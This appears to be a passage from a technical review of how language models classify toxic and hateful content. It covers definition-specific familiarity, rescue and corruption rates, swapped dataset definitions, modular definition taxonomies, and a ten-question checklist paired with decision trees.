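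### Comparing the model's concept with the dataset's

Casanova and colleagues then asked whether a model labels more accurately when its own concept of harm already resembles the dataset's definition. They call this resemblance definition-specific familiarity (DSF). Measuring it requires no labelled posts.

The researcher first names a concept, such as toxicity, and asks the model to "Describe, in your own words, what content qualifies as this concept." A sentence encoder then turns the model's answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the dataset's definition. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. DSF is the average cosine over six encoders:

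$$\text{DSF}(M, D) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} \cos\big(\phi_k(a_M), \phi_k(g_D)\big)$$

Here $a_M$ is model $M$'s answer, $g_D$ is the dataset's definition and $\phi_k$ is the $k$-th encoder. If a model describes toxicity as insults, threats and harassment, the DSF should be high, because GameTox's definition lists much the same things. The DSF should be lower if the model mentions only attacks on religious or ethnic groups.

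The analysis covers 54 model-dataset pairs, with the nine models each tested on the five main datasets and Jigsaw Unintended Bias. The plain correlation between DSF and zero-shot accuracy was +0.74, where +1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But this figure mixes differences between models with differences between datasets. The Kaggle comments had the lowest DSF of the main datasets and the lowest accuracy, and they might be hard for reasons unrelated to definitions.

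A partial correlation removes the differences between datasets. In effect, it subtracts the nine models' average DSF and average accuracy on each dataset from each model's own values. If the averages are 0.46 and 70%, a model with a DSF of 0.50 and an accuracy of 73% has adjusted values of +0.04 and +3 points. The correlation between adjusted DSF and adjusted accuracy was +0.41. Squaring it gives 0.17, so DSF accounts for about a sixth of the variation in accuracy between models on the same dataset.

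That is a moderate relationship, and its cause is uncertain. The calculation controls for the dataset but not for the model's general ability. A stronger model might write explanations that read more like published definitions and also label posts more accurately, without either causing the other. The 54 pairs come from only nine models, so they are not independent. Casanova and colleagues also tried other versions of DSF and chose the one that correlated most strongly with performance, which may make the relationship look stronger than it is. They acknowledge that showing causation would need an intervention, such as fine-tuning that changes only a model's DSF.

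DSF also compares only texts, and a model may label posts by a different standard from the one it describes. An encoder may also give nearly the same vector to two definitions that differ only in an exclusion, such as one for swearing that targets nobody in particular, even though exclusions often distinguish one dataset's labels from another's.

Still, the measure explained the models' success better than memorisation of the texts did. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a text and compared its continuation with the original. Their main measure of memorisation had a partial correlation of −0.19 with accuracy, and the correlations for two other memorisation measures were also slightly negative.

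The relationship between DSF and accuracy weakened to +0.25 when the prompt included the dataset's own definition, which is low enough that it could be due to chance. This fits the moderate view that a model's earlier concept of harm matters less once the prompt supplies another. It fits less well with the stronger claim that models ignore the definition they are given.

### Rescue and corruption

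Many answers may change even when the gain is only 1.7 points, as they did in Dragomir's experiment while accuracies stayed steady. Two rates measure these changes. The rescue rate is the share of zero-shot errors that become correct under a new prompt, and the corruption rate is the share of correct zero-shot answers that become wrong.

In an invented example, a model given no definition of harm labels 80 of 100 posts correctly. After the researcher adds a definition, 7 of the 20 errors become correct and 5 of the 80 correct answers become wrong. The rescue rate is 7/20 = 35%, and the corruption rate is 5/80 = 6.25%. Accuracy rises only from 80% to 82%, because the corruption rate applies to four times as many posts as the rescue rate.

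The real averages are similar. When given each dataset's own definition, the models changed 11.3% of their labels. In a yes-or-no task, every change either corrects an error or introduces one, so a net gain of 1.7 points implies about 6.5 corrections and 4.8 new errors per 100 posts. The definitions do affect the models' labels, but about 42% of the changes are errors.

Across all the prompts, Casanova and colleagues report a rescue rate of 34.8%. They describe nearly two-thirds of errors as resistant to any prompting strategy, but the figure doesn't establish this. It is an average over attempts, so an error that one prompt fixes and seven do not still counts mostly as a failure. The attempts also include swapped definitions, which nobody would choose to fix errors. Including them probably didn't lower the average much, since the rate for own definitions alone is about 33% by the arithmetic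 above.

Later prompts corrected 51.8% of the wrong answers that a model had given with a confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those given with a confidence above 90. The researchers call this decision stickiness. Very unsure answers were also hard to correct, but many of those items were fragments of game chat, such as "noob" or "bot", and the missing context was probably the problem.

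The researchers also tried to correct six of the models over three turns. The first turn added examples, the second added the dataset's own definition, and the third asked the model to reconsider. This corrected only 18.7% of errors, and only 8.5% of high-confidence errors. But each prompt also showed the model its earlier answers and confidence scores, which may have encouraged it to repeat those answers. That would help explain why three turns did worse than one ordinary prompt.

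Model size didn't predict which models were easier to correct. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had the highest rescue rate at 44.2%, compared with 31.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. But Mistral Small was also easy to mislead. Davidson's definition of hate speech, used on the other datasets, rescued 73.7% of Mistral Small's errors but made 21.0% of its correct answers wrong. *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions* (Martins dos Santos, 2026), a bachelor's thesis on Llama 3 8B, found that definitions also made that model's labels for individual HateCheck sentences less consistent.

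### What happened when the definitions changed places

The definition swap is the most direct test of whether guideline text transfers, because it measures transfer loss. The paper treats each dataset's own definition as the reference. Narrow definitions require an attack on someone's identity, medium ones also cover ordinary insults and threats, and broad ones extend to rude remarks or veiled insults. In the table, flagging bias is the share of posts the models flagged minus the share labeled harmful in the dataset, in percentage points.

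| Definition in the prompt | Breadth | Accuracy (%) | Flagging bias | Stated confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80.3 | | 87.0 |
| Dataset's own | Varies | 82.0 | Reference | 88.1 |
| Fox News, hate speech | Narrow | 82.6 | −7.2 | 90.6 |
| Twitter, hate speech | Narrow | 78.5 | −12.1 | 88.1 |
| GameTox, toxicity | Medium | 79.6 | +0.5 | 86.5 |
| OLID, offensive language | Medium | 81.9 | +5.1 | 89.1 |
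| Kaggle, toxicity | Broad | 81.1 | +8.8 | 85.0 |
| CONDA, gaming toxicity | Broad | 76.4 | +13.1 | 88.5 |

Narrow definitions led the models to flag too few posts, and broad ones led them to flag too many. A model with a fixed concept of toxicity would have flagged about the same number whatever the definition.

On these averages, the transfer loss runs from 5.6 points for CONDA's definition to −0.6 for the Fox News definition. The average for each transferred definition leaves out the dataset it came from. The Fox News definition appears to beat the datasets' own definitions by 82.6% to 82.0%, but only the 82.0% includes the Fox News comments, which are among the hardest to label. Accuracy by dataset allows a fairer comparison. The next table covers only the six models in the regressions.

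| Dataset | No definition | Fox News | Twitter | GameTox | OLID | Kaggle | CONDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 72.3 | – | 78.4 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 70.6 | 61.6 |
| Twitter | 90.1 | 88.7 | – | 89.1 | 84.4 | 85.7 | 80.8 |
| GameTox | 90.2 | 87.2 | 85.0 | – | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| OLID | 75.1 | 75.8 | 74.3 | 79.7 | – | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| Kaggle | 70.5 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.4 | – | 70.4 |

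On the four datasets where the Fox News definition replaced each dataset's own, the models averaged 81.5% with no definition and 81.8% with the Fox News one, a gain of only 0.3 points. The GameTox definition raised the average more, from 77.0% to about 80.1% on the four datasets it wasn't written for. That is a larger gain than the 2.2 points these six models got from each dataset's own definition across all five datasets. The two gains cover different sets of posts, so this doesn't prove that the GameTox definition was better than the ones it replaced.

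The results by dataset suggest that definitions transfer best between datasets that define harm about equally broadly. Fox News labels concern attacks on identity, and Davidson's narrow definition raised accuracy there by 6.1 points, while CONDA's broad one lowered it by 10.7. On OLID, which counts ordinary insults and profanity, the medium and broad definitions added between 4.6 and 4.8 points and the narrow ones made little difference. On GameTox, both narrow definitions made results worse. Overall, 14 of the 25 swaps scored higher than no definition and 11 scored lower, so copying a definition without checking its breadth would have been almost as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

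The Twitter results warrant some caution because only 5.8% of posts in the original dataset are hateful. If the sample had the same share, a model that flagged nothing would score about 94%, higher than any result in the Twitter row.

The Fox News results range from 61.6% to 78.4%, the widest spread in the experiment. Casanova and colleagues compare this spread of about 17 points with an average difference of about 5 points between models, and conclude that careful definition design matters more than choosing a better model. But they are comparing the most extreme dataset with an average. On the other four datasets, results with the swapped definitions differ by 5.6 to 8.3 points, so the choice of definition matters only slightly more than the choice among these nine models.

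### Confidence gave no warning

The models' stated confidence did not consistently fall when they had the wrong definition, so a platform could not rely on it to spot the mistake. Average confidence was 87.0% with no definition, 88.1% with the dataset's own definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with definitions swapped in from other datasets. Accuracy was lowest with the CONDA definition, yet the models were slightly more confident with it than with the datasets' own definitions.

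The researchers interpret a confidence score as a measure of how sure the model is that a post fits the definition in the prompt, so they don't think the models should have caught the error themselves. A model can be certain, and correct, that "you are awful at this" isn't hate speech even though the forum's owner wanted a rule against insults. To discover that mistake, someone has to check a sample of labels against what the owner wants.

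### Why a borrowed definition might win

If a swapped definition does produce better scores than the dataset's own, one possible reason is that it is closer to the model's prior concept. A model whose concept of toxicity is already a mixture of insults, threats and harassment may apply the GameTox definition more reliably than an unfamiliar rule. Casanova and colleagues suggest that some misaligned definitions match the model's internal concept better than the official ones do.

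They also mention that the labels may follow some other definition more closely than the published one. Suppose a forum's rules ban only attacks on immigrants, but its annotators also flagged ordinary insults. A definition that covers insults would then score higher even if the model followed both definitions perfectly. The higher score would reflect a fault in the published definition rather than a limit on the model.

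The second explanation is more likely for the Kaggle comments. Fortuna and colleagues found only label names for that dataset, with no definitions. As its definition, the experiment used a sentence associated with Perspective API, a comment-scoring tool, which describes toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The annotators may have applied a different definition. In the regression for the six models, this "own" definition improved the odds of a correct label by only 8% compared with swapped definitions. The Fox News dataset's own definition roughly doubled the odds.

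Wider evidence suggests that a dataset's labels may not match its written definition. *DefVerify* (2024) examined six widely used hate speech datasets and the models trained on them. For most of the datasets, the trained models failed to recognise aspects of hate speech that the dataset's definition explicitly names. Poor labels would cause this, but so could too few examples of the relevant kind.

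Decision stickiness has the same two explanations. When no prompt changes a model's confident answer, the model may have a stubborn prior, or it may be right and the label wrong. The researchers repeated the rescue analysis on Jigsaw Unintended Bias, a dataset designed to reduce bias against identity groups in the labels, and every model's rescue rate stayed below 40%. That makes this kind of label bias a less likely cause, but not other labelling errors. A cleaner test would have new annotators relabel a few hundred posts strictly by the published definition. If most of the sticky errors then disappeared, that would mean the original labels were at fault.

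How a definition is written may also matter. GameTox's definition is a numbered list of five categories, while the Kaggle one is a single sentence. Pan and colleagues recommended breaking a broad label into kinds of harm, as the GameTox definition does. That structure might explain the GameTox definition's success on other datasets better than the model's prior or anyone's labels do.

### When the definition contradicts the label's name

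Swapping toxicity definitions creates a mild conflict, since all six concern some kind of abuse. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who study political text, tried a harsher test in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* They kept a set of category names but shuffled the definitions. If the name "rally" now has the definition of a march, a model that follows the prompt should call a march a rally.

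Mistral 7B rarely followed the new definitions of the label names. On news reports about protests, 10.8% of its answers followed them and 55.8% kept the names' original meanings. On sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%, and most answers matched neither. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B followed the new definitions more often on the protest reports, at 24.5%, but still kept the original meanings 57.0% of the time. Fine-tuning on the original labels strengthened the models' tendency to use the original meanings in all six combinations of model and dataset that Mishra and colleagues tried.

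*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified political events, such as threats, protests and offers of aid. Detailed instructions raised macro-F1 from 0.457 to 0.633, a far larger gain than the average gain from guidelines in any part of the toxicity experiment. When the researchers shuffled the category names, scores against the new meanings fell to between 0.06 and 0.19. However, parts of the prompt still used the old names in their original sense, so the low scores may reflect contradictory instructions as well as the models' existing associations with those names.

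In a milder change to the same experiment, He and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as "LABEL_1", so the models had to rely mostly on the definitions. The models scored 0.57 on F1 weighted by class size when given short definitions, and 0.15 when given examples but no full definitions. Some original names remained in these prompts too, but the gap suggests that the models could use the written definitions. The familiar names may have made the models rely less on the definitions. A platform with an unusual idea of toxicity might therefore do better to call it "category A", though these experiments haven't shown this for harmful content.

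Models show a similar compromise when labeling hate speech. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) shuffled the definitions of "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal" on HateXplain. They scored the answers against the original labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. GPT-4 scored 0.42 with the correct definitions and 0.27 with shuffled ones. If it had fully followed the shuffled definitions, its score should have dropped to about zero or below. The small model Phi-3 fell from 0.20 to 0.06. Mistral 7B scored 0.05 both times, which is too low to tell which definitions it used.

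These experiments support the idea that models are pulled towards familiar meanings, but real guidelines seldom redefine "normal" as hate speech. More often they change the boundary of a familiar concept, for example by including insults or excluding political criticism. In the toxicity experiment, the models' classifications shifted in the right direction when the concept was made broader or narrower.

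### Evidence from newer models

The newest of the nine models in Casanova and colleagues' experiment dates from January 2025, and none is comparable to the best models of late 2026. Newer models may follow instructions better and so rely less on their own concept of harm. All the toxicity tasks had yes-or-no labels, so the results may not apply to a guideline that separates several kinds of harm.

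In a newer, narrower test, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four models in September 2026 on HateCheck sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 0.95. But two of them missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4.

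The models' explanations suggest a difference in the concept they applied. Hy4 tended to describe hostility towards women as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but described the same words about another group as an attack on a protected group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 sentence templates where it missed hate against women. The explanations may not give the real causes of the labels, but the misses are evident from the labels alone.

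Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt. It explicitly lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women did not close. The definition doesn't list immigrants, and one model began to miss hate against them when given it. Leaving a group out changed that model's labels more than naming a group did, so adding a group to a guideline may not stop a model from missing hate against it. The gap for women was small or absent in the other two models, so it isn't a fixed property of language models, and choosing a different model might help more than lengthening the definition.

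It is also unclear which part of training makes models keep to their own concept of toxicity. A model might pick up that concept from ordinary web text, or developers might train it in deliberately so that users can't easily prompt the model to overlook abuse. Casanova and colleagues tested only instruction-trained models, and they note that some of this resistance to change may be an intended safety feature. Comparing those models with versions from before instruction training would help to locate the source.

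## The case for reusing parts of definitions instead of whole ones

Swapping one whole definition for another changes several things at once, such as which groups it protects, what counts as an attack and what it exempts. Casanova and colleagues swapped whole definitions, so their results couldn't show which part of a borrowed definition had helped or hurt. An alternative is to treat a definition as a set of parts. Most definitions of hate speech require an attack on people because of their group, and they differ mainly in details, such as which groups they list or how they treat jokes. If the common parts work everywhere, a definition for a new forum can reuse them and add only what is specific to that forum.

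*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early scheme with five parts: the target group, that group's social dominance, the perpetrator's characteristics, the type of negative reference and the possible consequences. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2025) compared the components of definitions across cultures and domains, and found that models' answers changed with the complexity of the definition in the prompt. But testing whether parts transfer requires adding and removing them one at a time.

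### Fourteen elements from twenty definitions

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected twenty definitions and broke them down into fourteen conceptual elements in three layers. Thirteen of the definitions came from research papers, three from social media policies and two from official documents, and two were written by ChatGPT and Gemini.

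The foundational layer has four elements: the form of communication, the target, the problematic content and the "addressed attributes", meaning the group characteristics that motivate the attack. The Norland post has all four, since it is a text that attributes a fault to Norlanders because of where they come from. "You are always late", said to one person, lacks the addressed attributes, so it is at most offensive. Together, the four elements form a base definition of hate speech as content with "malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual" because of characteristics that the group shares.

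The next layer adds detail to the foundational elements. For example, it can specify problematic content as cursing, threats or calls for exclusion, or list characteristics such as race, religion and disability. The accessory layer adds new information: effects on society, effects on individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples and references to laws.

For their experiments, Melis and colleagues wrote one piece of text for each element, merging the two kinds of effects and leaving out examples and laws. Each piece kept the same wording in every definition, so prompts differed only in which elements they contained.

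They tested Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL, an older model with about 3 billion parameters. They used three datasets: HateCheck; Learning from the Worst, whose posts people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers; and Measuring Hate Speech, which contains real social media comments. For each model and dataset, they first looked for the best version of the base definition, then added accessory elements and the list of characteristics to it. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows the highest score among the seventeen recombined definitions.

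| Model | Dataset | No definition | Own definition | Base definition | Best recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | HateCheck | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3 | Learning from the Worst | 72.1 | 73.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 | Measuring Hate Speech | 75.9 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| Mistral | HateCheck | 78.6 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| Mistral | Learning from the Worst | 56.1 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 62.2 |
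| Mistral | Measuring Hate Speech | 79.1 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| Flan-T5 | HateCheck | 72.2 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| Flan-T5 | Learning from the Worst | 61.0 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
| Flan-T5 | Measuring Hate Speech | 74.2 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

Llama 3 lost 8.1 points on HateCheck when it was given the dataset's own definition. Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck was in its training data, which would inflate its score without a definition. No single definition was best for all three models. Flan-T5 benefited from every definition, while Mistral improved only with definitions that included the accessory elements. On Measuring Hate Speech, Mistral and Llama 3 both scored at least as well without a definition as with one.

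In all nine cases, the best of seventeen recombinations scored higher than the dataset's own definition. But it was chosen by its score on the test posts, which wouldn't be possible on a forum without labelled posts. A fairer comparison uses the same text in every case. The base definition with a fuller description of the target beat the dataset's own definition in six of the nine cases, including all three with Flan-T5, but beat having no definition in only four. A generic definition built from common parts can therefore match a dataset's own, but partly because the datasets' own definitions weren't much use to these models.

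### A clause that helps one model and hurts another

The scores also show whether a single element has the same effect on each dataset. The next table gives the change in macro-F1, in points, from adding one more element to a definition that already includes the list of characteristics.

| Added element | Model | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | Llama 3 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
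| Implicit hate | Mistral | +3.9 | +4.9 | +0.3 |
| Implicit hate | Flan-T5 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Exceptions | Llama 3 | 0.0 | −1.3 | +1.6 |
| Exceptions | Mistral | −0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Exceptions | Flan-T5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Consequences | Llama 3 | −2.3 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Consequences | Mistral | +1.6 | +2.4 | −0.2 |
| Consequences | Flan-T5 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.3 |

An element usually changed a given model's score in the same direction on every dataset. For example, the implicit-hate clause lowered Llama 3's score and raised Mistral's on all three datasets. This is probably the experiment's best evidence that elements transfer between datasets, although they clearly don't transfer between models. Flan-T5's changes are too small to interpret, especially because it gave the same answer in all three runs for only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the posts.

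The models' existing biases explain much of this. Llama 3 tends to flag harmless posts, and a reminder that hate can be implicit makes it flag more. Mistral tends to miss hateful posts, so the same reminder corrects it. The reminder may be changing each model's threshold for flagging posts while conveying little about how any dataset defines hate.

The choice of test posts could also make the effects look more consistent than they are. Melis and colleagues sampled the other two datasets to match HateCheck, so about 68% of the posts were hateful in all three. For testing, *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) used a later version of Measuring Hate Speech with its natural balance, where only 24% of comments were hateful. Extra false alarms hurt performance more when most posts are harmless, so Mistral's small gain on that dataset from the implicit-hate clause might well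 become a loss at the natural balance.

### Which mistakes each clause moved

HateCheck labels each sentence with the ability it tests, so the team could see which errors changed. They grouped the sentences into five classes, three of which show the effect of the clauses best. Misleading harmless sentences include quotations that condemn hate and insults aimed at one person. Disguised hate uses altered spelling, such as numbers in place of letters. Indirect hate includes implied insults and hate phrased as a question or an opinion. The figures are error rates in percent. All the definitions with added clauses include the list of characteristics.

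| Model | Sentences | No definition | With implicit hate | With exceptions | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Misleading harmless | 34.8 | 28.4 | 23.3 | 26.0 |
| Mistral | Disguised hate | 20.8 | 19.8 | 29.2 | 24.2 |
| Mistral | Indirect hate | 18.8 | 15.7 | 27.1 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3 | Misleading harmless | 47.6 | 67.2 | 53.9 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3 | Disguised hate | 5.1 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
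| Llama 3 | Indirect hate | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Under the exception clause, attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech. With this clause, Mistral wrongly flagged fewer misleading sentences but missed more indirect hate. With the implicit-hate clause, which mentions irony, stereotypes and misinformation, Mistral missed a smaller share of indirect hate. Using both clauses gave results in between, so their effects partly cancelled out.

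The clauses also affected how sentences they don't cover were classified. Mistral missed many more slurs and threats disguised with numbers when the prompt included an exception for attacks on someone's opinions, even though that exception doesn't apply to them. The clause seems to have made Mistral less likely to flag content in general.

Llama 3's results show the limits of adding parts to a definition. The best version of the base definition for this model raised its error rate on misleading harmless sentences from 47.6% to 60.0%, and adding the exception clause lowered it only to 53.9%. Averaged over all the definitions, the model also misjudged about 94% of the sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. None of the tested elements covers quotation. Dragomir ran the same model with definitions that do deal with context. These helped, but the model still misjudged most of the sentences.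 It got 3% right with a basic definition, 22% with one that excluded references to hate speech, and 34% with the definition modelled on Reddit's policy.

### The same parts in different words

A definition's wording can affect the score even when its elements stay the same. Melis and colleagues point out that Llama 3 scored 74.2 with the definition published with Measuring Hate Speech and 70.7 with their base definition, although they describe the two as having exactly the same elements. Their own inventory also lists the fuller description of the target in the published definition, but adding that to the base definition raised the score only to 72.0. Wording alone therefore accounted for at least two points, as much as most of the added elements did.

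*The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations* (Bunovska, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, compared definitions built from Khurana and colleagues' five parts with definitions taken from Bulgarian and Croatian law and from Meta's and Reddit's policies. It tested them with Flan-T5 and a small Qwen model on an extended version of HateCheck. With Flan-T5, the two definitions built from parts raised F1 by 0.033 and 0.039, which was less than Reddit's policy (0.048) and Bulgarian law (0.040) but more than Croatian law (0.015) and Meta's policy (0.009). With Qwen, they raised F1 by less than 0.003, while Reddit's policy and both laws each raised it by about 0.015.

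Bunovska concludes that laws and platform policies generally steer models better than definitions built from components. The Qwen results fit this, but the Flan-T5 results are mixed. The gains are also hard to compare because the correct labels changed with the definition. Bulgarian law doesn't protect gender or sexual orientation, so many sentences that the models had flagged became false alarms under it. Any prompt that made a model flag fewer sentences would have corrected many of these errors, even if the model understood the law poorly.

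The relabelling is a good use of components. Each annotated sentence in the extended HateCheck records who the target is, whether the group is dominant and what kind of attack the sentence contains. Bunovska could work out new labels for each definition by matching these records against the definition's parts, without asking anyone to judge thousands of sentences again.

Copying part of a definition also copies its omissions. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which doesn't list immigrants, the gap between Hy4 Preview's miss rates for immigrants and for other groups grew from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. In 13 of the newly missed cases, the model's stated reason was that the list didn't include immigrants. The list in Melis and colleagues' taxonomy ends with "or other characteristics", which might prevent such literal readings, but nobody has tested this.

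### Ten questions and a small tree

A researcher can also ask the model about each part separately, instead of combining the parts into a prompt, and decide afterwards what the answers mean. In *xList-Hate*, Girón and colleagues did this by comparing ten definitions from platforms, international bodies and civil society groups, and turning the recurring conditions into ten yes-or-no questions. The table lists shortened versions of the questions, with plausible answers for the Norland post, "People who move here from Norland are always late. Typical."

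| No. | Question | Norland post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the text target someone for a protected characteristic, such as nationality? | Yes |
| 2 | Is it derogatory because of that characteristic? | Yes |
| 3 | Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes? | Yes |
| 4 | Does it dehumanise or demonise a group? | No |
| 5 | Does it blame a group for society's problems or accuse it of wrongdoing? | No |
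| 6 | Does it encourage exclusion or unequal rights? | No |
| 7 | Does it threaten the group or wish it harm? | No |
| 8 | Does it call on others to attack the group? | No |
| 9 | Is the speaker serious, rather than quoting, reporting or joking? | Yes |
| 10 | Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked or demeaned? | Yes |

The model answers each checklist question in a separate request. This takes ten model calls per post but avoids order effects, because one answer can't influence the next. *Rating the Raters* (2026) puts a similar set of ten survey items, plus a question about target groups, into a single prompt, and also has a version with the questions in reverse order. Each checklist request also contains a short rationale for the question and some worked examples. If the model refuses to answer, the software uses whichever of "Yes" and "No" has the higher probability.

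The result is a vector of ten bits. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the Norland post becomes

$$z = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1)$$

A decision tree assigns a label to each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible vectors, since the answers alone don't determine whether a post is hate speech. To build the tree, a program takes posts that already have all ten answers and a label from the dataset. It finds the question that best separates hateful posts from harmless ones, splits the posts by their answers to it, and repeats the process within each group. Each final group, or leaf, must hold at least 1% of the training posts. The tree uses a new post's answers to sort it into a leaf, then gives it the most common label among the training posts there.

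Suppose Forum A's annotators counted stereotypes as hate speech. Its tree might start with question 3 and, after a yes, continue to question 9. The Norland post has a yes for both, and the annotators labelled most such posts hateful, so the tree labels it hateful. Forum B's annotators counted only severe attacks. Its tree might start with question 4 and, after a no, continue to question 7. The Norland post has a no for both, and the annotators labelled most such posts harmless, so the tree labels it harmless. The language model gave the same ten answers in both cases. Only the rules for turning those answers into a label differ, and anyone can see the difference by comparing the two trees.

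Real trees are longer. One tree, fitted to Measuring Hate Speech using answers from Mistral Small, classified a remark that women are worthless with five questions. The answers indicated a slur or stereotype, a serious speaker, no threat, dehumanising language and no scapegoating, so the tree labelled the remark hateful, as the dataset does.

The trees relied most on questions 4, 7, 3, 9 and 8, in that order, across datasets, models and model sizes, which supports the idea that a few parts of a definition matter everywhere. Question 1 had little influence, even though an attack on a protected group is the core of nearly every definition. Girón and colleagues suggest that the other questions make it redundant, since people seldom dehumanise or threaten a group without naming or implying it.

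### How the checklist compares with asking directly

Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with a plain zero-shot question about whether a text is hate speech, using eight models and five datasets. To keep the comparison fair, they tested each dataset with trees fitted to other datasets. The checklist had a higher ROC AUC in 37 of the 40 comparisons. With Mistral Small, it raised the ROC AUC from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain, from 0.686 to 0.796 on Measuring Hate Speech and from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck. It scored slightly lower in the other three comparisons, which involved Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model ran in a compressed form.

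The checklist prompts contained rationales and worked examples, and the trees had learned from thousands of labels, while the zero-shot prompt had none of these, so splitting up the concept doesn't explain all of the gain. Shubeli and colleagues' direct prompts to Llama 3, averaged over ten wordings, reached 0.877 on HateXplain, higher than any checklist result on that dataset, even with a tree fitted to it. The two teams prepared the labels differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the zero-shot baseline seems to have been weak. A useful test that is still missing would compare the checklist with ten differently worded direct questions, which would take the same ten model calls.

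These results also don't show whether the checklist flags the right number of posts, although Girón and colleagues say a platform can reset the threshold with a little local data.

### When a tree moves to another dataset

The tree learns from labels, so part of the system is still specific to one dataset. The table shows results for trees that the researchers fitted to one dataset and tested on another, alongside results for language models they fine-tuned on the same data. Each figure is the average ROC AUC over the eight models.

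| Tested on | Labels from | Checklist and tree | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.806 | 0.909 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Stormfront | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| HateXplain | HateXplain | 0.784 | 0.921 |
| HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.760 | 0.830 |
| HateXplain | Stormfront | 0.735 | 0.793 |
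| Stormfront | Stormfront | 0.877 | 0.937 |
| Stormfront | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.851 | 0.884 |
| Stormfront | HateXplain | 0.814 | 0.808 |

Stormfront is a set of posts from a white supremacist forum. On the same test posts, a tree learned from another dataset scored 0.02 to 0.06 lower than one learned from the posts' own dataset. This is similar to a transfer loss, except that a learned tree is swapped instead of a written text. The fine-tuned models lost 0.05 to 0.16. The trees were clearly more stable, though their scores were also lower to begin with. Even after transfer, the fine-tuned models scored higher than the trees in five of the six cases, though only barely in two of them.

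The averages hide large differences between models. Girón and colleagues also tested on HateCheck and ETHOS, a small collection of social media comments, and averaged each model's results over the four datasets it hadn't trained on. With labels from Measuring Hate Speech, fine-tuning scored higher than the checklist for all eight models. The checklist scored higher for five models with labels from HateXplain and for three with labels from Stormfront. The most extreme case was Mistral Small, which averaged 0.658 on other datasets after fine-tuning on HateXplain, against 0.901 with the checklist. The fine-tuned version scored only 0.524 on HateCheck, close to guessing, while every other language model fine-tuned on HateXplain scored at least 0.77 there. Something probably went wrong in that training run, so it is a poor example of how fine-tuned models usually perform on other datasets.

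The checklist was a poor choice for the smallest models. Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters averaged 0.569 on other datasets with a tree from HateXplain, compared with 0.788 after fine-tuning. A model this small apparently answers many of the checklist questions badly, and the tree can't recover information missing from the answers.

### How many labels the tree needs

A method that works with a few dozen labels would suit a small forum much better than one that needs thousands. The trees in these experiments had far more than a few dozen. The Measuring Hate Speech data contains 39,568 comments, and HateXplain's training portion has more than 15,000 posts. *xList-Hate* calls the approach "low-resource at the training stage", but this refers to computing power. Fitting a tree takes almost no time once the language model has produced its answers. Producing them for Measuring Hate Speech took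 between two and thirty hours on one graphics card, depending on the model.

The experiments don't vary the number of labels, so the minimum needed is unknown. A tree with ten yes-or-no inputs should need far fewer than a neural network. A few hundred posts might be enough to learn that one forum counts stereotypes and another doesn't, but finer distinctions would need more. In examples that Girón and colleagues print from the Measuring Hate Speech tree, the majority label appears to cover only 51% to 60% of the training posts in the final leaf. If a leaf holds 300 posts, the standard error of that share is about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 300} \approx 0.03$, so a 51% majority could easily be a minority in another sample. With 30 posts, the standard error is about 0.09, and even a 60% majority is uncertain.

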